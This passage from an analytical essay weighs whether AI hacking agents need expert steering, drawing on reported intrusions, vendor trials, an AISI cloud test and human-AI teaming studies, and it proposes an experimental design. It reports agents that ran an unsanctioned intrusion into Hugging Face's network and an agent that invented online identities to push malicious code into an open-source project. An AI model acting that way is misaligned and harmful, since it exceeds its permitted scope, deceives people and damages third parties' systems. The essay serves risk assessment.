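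Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, so the agents averaged two or three actions a minute. Hugging Face said that such agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster. An expert who steers an agent away from dead ends saves less time when the agent can try another route so quickly.

Hugging Face also had defenders. Its security team and their AI tools detected and stopped the intruder, but only after the agents had moved through several parts of the network. The intrusion is better evidence than a range result would be that agents can join steps on a real company's systems, but it doesn't show that they can keep going once defenders respond.

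The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about what a single agent can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents divided the work and built on one another's discoveries. They pooled the budgets of separate test runs and may have given each other some of the help a human guide would provide. They also judged poorly whether the attack was worthwhile, since it did not improve their test scores.

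At first, Hugging Face had only its own log of more than 17,000 events and did not know which model had caused them. A victim's log can show that software carried out an attack, but it can't easily rule out that a person occasionally gave the software instructions. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that nobody had directed them.

Criminals may now deliberately run attacks without a human joining the steps. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first intrusion by hackers with no human involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studies newly released security fixes, infers the flaws they close, and writes and uses exploits for those flaws. The victims included French media, entertainment and education websites.

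The people who built that system may have put their own expertise into its design. Getting from a flaw to a break-in can also take far fewer steps than it took to get through Hugging Face's clusters. The evidence Otto describes, which includes the hackers' code and victim data on one of their servers, shows more about the system's design than about what its operators did day to day.

### Professionals who check the output

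Accounts from security companies seem to contradict the Hugging Face case. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 consistently found that the models did best alongside experienced researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026).

Much of the human effort they describe went into checking the models' claims:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with the models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about the systems they were searching.
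- XBOW, which makes an AI penetration tester, found Mythos extremely good at reviewing source code but weaker at validating exploits.
- Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, said Mythos found one minor bug in its code, along with several false positives and another issue that the project considered insignificant.

Cisco judged the models' output useless without review because they made so many plausible but wrong claims. It got better results when it told the models to make checkable claims and then verify their own findings.

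These users were mostly looking for flaws, not moving through a network, so their need for experts is weak evidence that chaining the steps of an attack requires them. The limited evidence on chaining goes against the argument for steering, because Palo Alto Networks found the models increasingly able to link minor flaws into workable attacks.

An intruder also has less to check than a defender, because a software company has to investigate every report and decide whether to fix it, while an intruder can try the exploits and use whichever works. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, said attackers wouldn't face the same learning curve because they already understand how attacks work. That makes experts among the attackers more dangerous, but not because they have to choose the model's next step.

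Several of these companies sell security products or expertise, so they have a reason to emphasise the value of skilled people. They also have to answer to customers for mistakes. Most of the 167 practitioners whom Yu and colleagues surveyed likewise wanted people to stay involved even if AI could do all the technical work.

### Where Kettle stepped back in

The best support for expert steering in professional work comes from *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026). Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites. He built the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents and tests new attacks of a kind he had studied for four years. It generated 30,000 ideas from 138 technical specifications, tried them on websites whose owners permit testing, and found about 700 vulnerable targets.

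The system could run without Kettle, but he concluded that a researcher should return at one stage, which he calls the cascade, where each discovery becomes the starting point for the next idea. In his summary of the project, PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), he says an expert can be "a massive amplifier" for an AI research system. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, describes Kettle's role as recognising which unusual results were worth pursuing.

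In one cascade, Kettle investigated an odd response from a website and changed the software to look for similar ones. He repeated this with the new results and found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used web program. Every step needed his analysis, but the discovery also depended on several lucky accidents. Kettle suggests that a different design might have let the system make such changes by itself.

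Kettle then tried to automate the cascade by asking a model to explain each finding and extend the idea. The model made useful small connections but missed broader ones that he could see, even with heavy prompting. It also proposed a new class of flaw, which he named Shared-Parser Confusion and regards as one of the project's most significant discoveries. The model made this connection only some of the time, and Kettle recognised its importance and validated it. He believes neither would have found it alone.

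In that case, the model made the connection and the expert judged its value, which differs from the division of labour in the argument for steering. Also, Kettle's cascades join ideas in a research project rather than steps in an intrusion. An expert may add more to a search for new kinds of attack than to an attack that uses known ones.

Kettle's advice did not always work, either. The agents that had to turn a promising result into a proven attack made beginners' mistakes that he couldn't correct with instructions, so he had to change their tools. He also had ordinary code decide whether an attack had succeeded, and eventually the system produced no false positives.

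Some of his help was only repairing his own software. A bug in the testing program had been blocking some of the system's ideas for months. After he fixed it, the system used one of those ideas overnight to find a flaw across most of a bank's public infrastructure.

Kettle also ran a small experiment on expert hints. He asked leading models to come up with a technique he had invented but never published. They never succeeded with a general question and succeeded 5% of the time with a more specific one. He then added a hint, the older technique that had inspired his own, and the success rate fell to zero because the models copied the wrong part of it. When he repeated the test with newer models, the hint raised their success rate to 30%.

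The same hint from the same expert therefore hurt one generation of models and helped the next. This suggests that better models can make better use of advice, so experts may not matter less as models improve. But the result covers only one technique, and the hint came from someone who already knew the answer.

### Five steps for less than £150

AISI's cloud test comes closer to comparing an agent with and without a guide. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

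AISI's staff used three methods:

| Method | What people did during the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviewed the source code | Little at first, then a lot of checking | The most serious-sounding reports, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable |
| An agent attacked the platform by itself | Nothing, after they had set up the test | Found the hidden route |
| A security researcher worked with a model | Approved each action and followed the best leads by hand | Found the hidden route |

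One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step attack route that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it.

The agent therefore did not need a human guide to join these five steps. Nobody had planted the misconfiguration as a puzzle, so the agent had to discover that a route existed as well as follow it. But people had set its goal and starting point, and engineers checked its findings.

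The comparison can't measure how much a guide adds, because AISI does not report how often each method succeeded or how long it took. The person may have found the route sooner or more reliably. The researcher's approval of each action doesn't necessarily mean the model needed help, since careful testers would want that control on a system their colleagues use.

The source-code review took the most staff time overall because experienced engineers had to separate real problems from false alarms. It was the easiest to start, and AISI had expected it to need the least human effort. As in the companies' accounts, people were needed more to judge reports than to plan an attack.

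### Attacks that nobody reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. The AI ran on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in 197. Autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks together made up none of the listed attacks in 2024, 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

Many of the entries are scams that used a faked voice or video, so they had no series of attack steps for an agent to join. The totals also include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Even detailed records may not capture who joined the steps. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and noted that the catalogue has no entry for an AI that runs the whole sequence by itself.

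Unreported failures are a bigger problem. Suppose criminals launch 10,000 attacks with unaided agents, and 1% succeed. They launch another 200 with expert guidance, and half succeed. If only successes become public, there will be 100 reports of each kind. Guidance will then appear to make no difference, even though it makes an attack 50 times as likely to succeed.

We occasionally hear about a failure when the people running the agent choose to disclose it, but a criminal would have no reason to do so. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during one of AISI's tests. The agent invented online identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

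Successful attacks may also differ in how easily defenders notice them. Google's analysts found that the automated tools they studied sacrifice stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence. The database might miss an experienced intruder who guides an agent quietly, and so understate how often experts are involved.

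## When does a low autonomous score fail to imply a large gain from experts?

Most failed attacks stay secret, so real cases can't show how much expert guidance adds. The argument for guidance therefore depends on inferring that if an agent working alone scores badly on tests, an expert could get far more out of it. That inference can fail even if agents are bad at joining the steps of an attack.

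### Whose score went up?

In an invented example, an agent alone completes 20% of a set of attacks, an expert alone completes 50%, and the two together complete 60%. The expert's steering raises the agent's score by 40 percentage points, but the agent raises the expert's score by only 10. The 40 points are not a measure of danger, because the expert could already complete half of the attacks alone.

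The 40 points may not reveal any hidden ability in the agent either. Imagine that the expert and the agent attack separate copies of each network and never communicate. At least one of them will succeed in between 50% and 70% of the attacks, depending on how much their successes overlap:

| Overlap | At least one succeeds alone | What 60% together would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The expert completes every attack the agent does | 50% | The pair completes some attacks that neither completes alone |
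| Their successes are independent | 60% | Working together adds nothing |
| They never complete the same attack | 70% | Working together loses some attacks |

Researchers can't tell these cases apart using averages, so they need the results for each attack. In the student competition that Tang and colleagues studied, agents generally solved a larger share of the challenges than human teams, except in reverse engineering. If people and agents have different strengths, a pair can look impressive just by combining those strengths.

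Defenders of the argument can answer that success rates don't measure speed. Suppose an expert needs eight hours to attempt an attack alone, but only two when an agent does most of the work. In a 40-hour week, the expert alone attempts five attacks and completes an average of 2.5. With the agent, the expert attempts 20 and completes an average of 12. The success rate rises only ten points, from 50% to 60%, while the number of completed attacks increases almost fivefold.

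The evidence is mixed on whether AI speeds up stronger or weaker participants more. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing on its NeuroGrid competition, describes the best AI teams as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable". The speed gain was largest among the top teams, but teams chose whether to use AI. In RAND's randomised trial, Aguirre and colleagues found a larger speed gain for novices. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but both speedups could be due to chance.

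The speed experts gain from agents is a good reason to worry about experts who use them. It is weaker evidence that autonomous scores understate agents' ability to carry out whole attacks, because an expert can save a lot of time by giving an agent only the routine work.

### Help from someone who knows the answer

Suppose the agent in the bookshop has a foothold, eight plausible leads and three hours left, and each lead takes an hour to check. A helper who has read the solution can name the right lead immediately, but an expert who hasn't read it has time to check only three. Picking three at random would find the right one 38% of the time, and experience might raise that to 60%. The helper's 40-point advantage over the experienced expert comes from knowing the answer, which skill wouldn't provide in a real attack.

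A test with an informed helper therefore measures something close to the upper limit of the gain from experts. That may apply to the tripled score in AutoPenBench, since the paper does not say what the guide knew.

An upper limit is still useful. If an agent fails when someone tells it where to go, an expert who has to work that out is unlikely to make it succeed. If informed help works well, the agent can evidently carry out the steps, but it is uncertain whether an expert could find them in time. Some attackers also have inside knowledge. A former employee of the bookshop, for example, might know which machine holds the accounts.

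The limit isn't strict, because a live expert without the solution can respond to a failed command, while a hint written in advance can't.

Hindsight can also affect which attempts experts assist. The developers in Tang and colleagues' study helped their agent only with the five challenges it had already failed. An agent that solves a kind of challenge 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, and it still has a 30% chance on the fourth. If all five challenges were like this, a fourth attempt without help would solve 1.5 of them on average, close to the two solved with the developers' help. The failure with the graphical program was probably different, but the calculation shows why researchers who bring in experts only after failures need to repeat the same attempts without them.

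### Gains that need no expert

A low score may also reflect the test's limits, since larger token budgets have raised scores without human help. Some older tests had very tight limits. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12 of 50 challenges and often made simple mistakes, such as inventing a setting that a tool didn't have. An expert could correct such mistakes, but so could a program that checks commands before they run.

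An agent's scaffold can make some tasks nearly impossible. In Tang and colleagues' competition, one agent's network tool couldn't maintain an interactive session with a website, and the agent solved neither of the two web challenges. Another agent with the same model and a better tool solved both. If a person had operated the website for the first agent, its score might have risen, and researchers could have attributed the gain to the person's guidance when the person had only made up for the tool's limitation.

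Suppose that, in the invented example, a larger budget and a better scaffold raise the agent's score from 20% to 45%, and adding an expert then raises it to 60%. The expert adds only 15 of the 40 percentage points gained. The expert's share might be different if the expert were added first, since an expert can compensate for a bad tool.

Supporters of the argument are still right that the original 20% score was misleading, because it understated what people could do with the model. But people don't have to be experts to benefit from a bigger budget or a better tool, so the error is more worrying than the argument supposes.

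### When people hold agents back

An expert can also make a capable agent less effective. The standard evidence that people sometimes do this with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

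People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments that they discuss shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
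| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If the same is true of hacking, an expert might improve a weak agent's results but worsen those of a stronger successor.

These experiments mostly predate modern language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, so the losses might have been disappearing as AI improved.

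Later evidence suggests that they haven't disappeared. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a test of the AI alone, so the rest could not have shown people holding the AI back.

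These averages may not apply well to hacking. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision, whereas a tester who guides a hacking agent leaves most decisions to the agent. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where steering could matter most. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

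Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more optimistic explanation. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had any conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger party alone with that feedback (g = 0.12), but slightly worse without it (g = −0.17). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

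The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. But perhaps people hold AI back mainly if they have no chance to learn when it is reliable.

Hacking provides some of that feedback. An expert can test whether a password opens the file server, and can learn within hours which of an agent's claims to believe. Experts get much less feedback when they abandon a route. Tester A13 accepted the agent's report of a dead end and stopped, and nothing on the network showed that the report was probably wrong.

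People also misjudge networks. In Yu and colleagues' trial, tester A17 misread information about how the network was connected. The agent pointed out the mistake, and A17 changed the later tests. An agent that only followed A17's instructions might have spent hours on the wrong plan.

In that trial, the agent's single run without people scored more points than the average assisted tester but did no better at getting inside the network, so whether people held the agent back depends on which result we count.

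### Multiplying attackers or creating new ones

If a dangerous agent needs an expert, the number of experts limits its use. Suppose 1,000 people can guide an intrusion and each works 40 hours a week. If an attack takes 20 hours of expert time, they can attempt 2,000 attacks a week. An agent that cuts the expert time to two hours raises the limit to 20,000, but the same 1,000 people are behind all the attacks.

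An agent that works without an expert removes this limit. The number of attacks then depends on how many people want to attack, what the AI costs and how many vulnerable targets exist. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws. They conclude from RAND's retest that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks of that difficulty.

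Even though experts are scarce, a tenfold increase in their attacks could do a lot of damage, and software can pass an expert's knowledge on to many users.

An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob may not need expert guidance. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would complete 12 attacks when run against 60 similar targets, as many as the guided expert in the earlier example completes in a week. With a low autonomous score, this attacker can still succeed but has to spend more on AI.

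Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a way to compare these dangers. Their framework asks which stages of an attack are expensive for people and whether AI makes those stages cheaper. They started with more than 12,000 attempts to misuse AI in cyberattacks and selected a set of typical attack chains. For each stage they consider four costs:

- the time it takes
- the human effort it needs
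- the specialist knowledge it requires
- the difficulty of repeating it against many targets

Researchers next design tests for the resource-intensive stages. These tests can compare how long a task takes with and without AI, or use the complexity of the instructions an AI needs as a rough sign of how much its user must know. Researchers then combine the savings into one score, which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

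An autonomous score can be a poor guide to these savings. Suppose that in the bookshop an expert needs two hours for each of five steps, but 30 hours to obtain administrator rights on the file server, which is the fifth step of six. Compare two imaginary agents:

| | Agent that does everything except obtain administrator rights | Agent that only obtains administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed alone from the start | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
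| Expert hours saved | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Increase in the expert's speed | 1.3 times | 4 times |

The agent with the lower score is far more useful to the expert. The argument for steering is right about such an agent, because it can perform a valuable step that only a person can make use of. But we can't identify this kind of agent from a low score alone, since an agent that could do none of the steps would also score zero and save the expert nothing.

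Rodriguez and colleagues' framework also distinguishes "throughput uplift", which means more or faster attacks, from "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Saving time mostly helps people who already have the skill, but new attackers can take part when an attack requires less knowledge. However, their test of Gemini measured only how often the model succeeded alone, so they had to infer the savings for a human attacker.

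### A fair test

Researchers could test the argument by comparing an expert alone, an agent alone, and both together on the same networks. It would help to add a fourth group, where the agent works without a person but gets an automatic message to keep going or try something else whenever it stops. Tester A12 got an agent past a supposed dead end with similar advice. Without the fourth group, researchers might credit expertise with a gain that came from persistence.

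Every agent should have the same model, scaffold and tools, unlike the two versions of PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues tested. They did apply one useful rule to both versions, a ban on scanners that do most of an assessment by themselves.

The groups also need equal limits on time and tokens. An agent that waits for a person's replies uses fewer tokens in eight hours than one that never stops, so researchers should set both limits and report which ran out first.

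The experts must not have seen the solution, and they should be present from the start instead of joining after a failure. Researchers should also check whether the model already knows the network. Yu and colleagues gave their model the network's entry address and the scenario's name, then asked six questions about details they had kept secret. It answered none correctly, so it had probably not seen the network in training.

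Each expert should attack a given network only once, because afterwards they know the way in. Experts should be randomly assigned to work alone or with the agent. The test also needs several networks, since most of the successful assisted attacks in Yu and colleagues' trial relied on a single entry point.

The number of runs researchers need depends on which gain they want to measure. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), they need about 23 runs per group to tell a 20% success rate from 60%, and nearly 390 to tell 50% from 60%. A small study could therefore detect a large gain from adding an expert to the agent, but not a small gain from giving the agent to an expert. At eight hours a run and $60 an hour, the experts' time for the larger comparison would cost about $370,000. Measuring time or partial progress instead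 of only finished attacks could make the study cheaper.

A log should record every intervention. Yu and colleagues had two experts classify each one independently, with a third to help settle disagreements. A fair test would also record what information each message gave the agent. An expert might point to a password already in the agent's notes, suggest an idea from experience, or supply a password they found by hand. The first two could bring out an ability the agent already had, while the third is the expert's own work.

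In a simulated network, researchers can test more directly whether an expert's message helped. They can save the network and the agent's records just before the message, then continue from that point 20 times, ten with the message and ten with a plain instruction to continue. If the agent reaches the next machine in eight of the runs with the message and two of the runs without it, the message probably helped.

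The researchers should report results separately for novices, ordinary professionals and highly experienced attackers. Each group should have enough people that one unusually good or bad guide can't determine its result. Neither RAND's trial nor Yu and colleagues' could provide such a result for highly experienced attackers.

The invented results below show how the four groups could separate the explanations:

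| Agent alone | Agent with automatic messages | Expert alone | Expert and agent | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 85% | The expert and the agent achieve much more together than apart |
| 20% | 55% | 50% | 60% | The agent has hidden ability, but persistence brings out most of it |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 55% | The expert does most of the work |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 25% | The expert barely helps the agent, and using it holds the expert back |
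| 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% | The agent has little left to gain |

The first result would confirm that steering brings out a large hidden capability, because 85% is more than the 70% the two could reach by pooling separate successes. To confirm that experts do this by joining the steps, the repeated runs would also have to show that the gain came from advice about what to do next. If most of it came from exploits or passwords the expert supplied, the usual explanation would be wrong.

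If the fourth result were repeated on several networks with a model that does well on single steps, it would refute the argument as it applies to that model. The third result would count against a large hidden capability, but a large gain in speed would still be possible, so researchers should also report how many hours of an expert's time each completed attack took.
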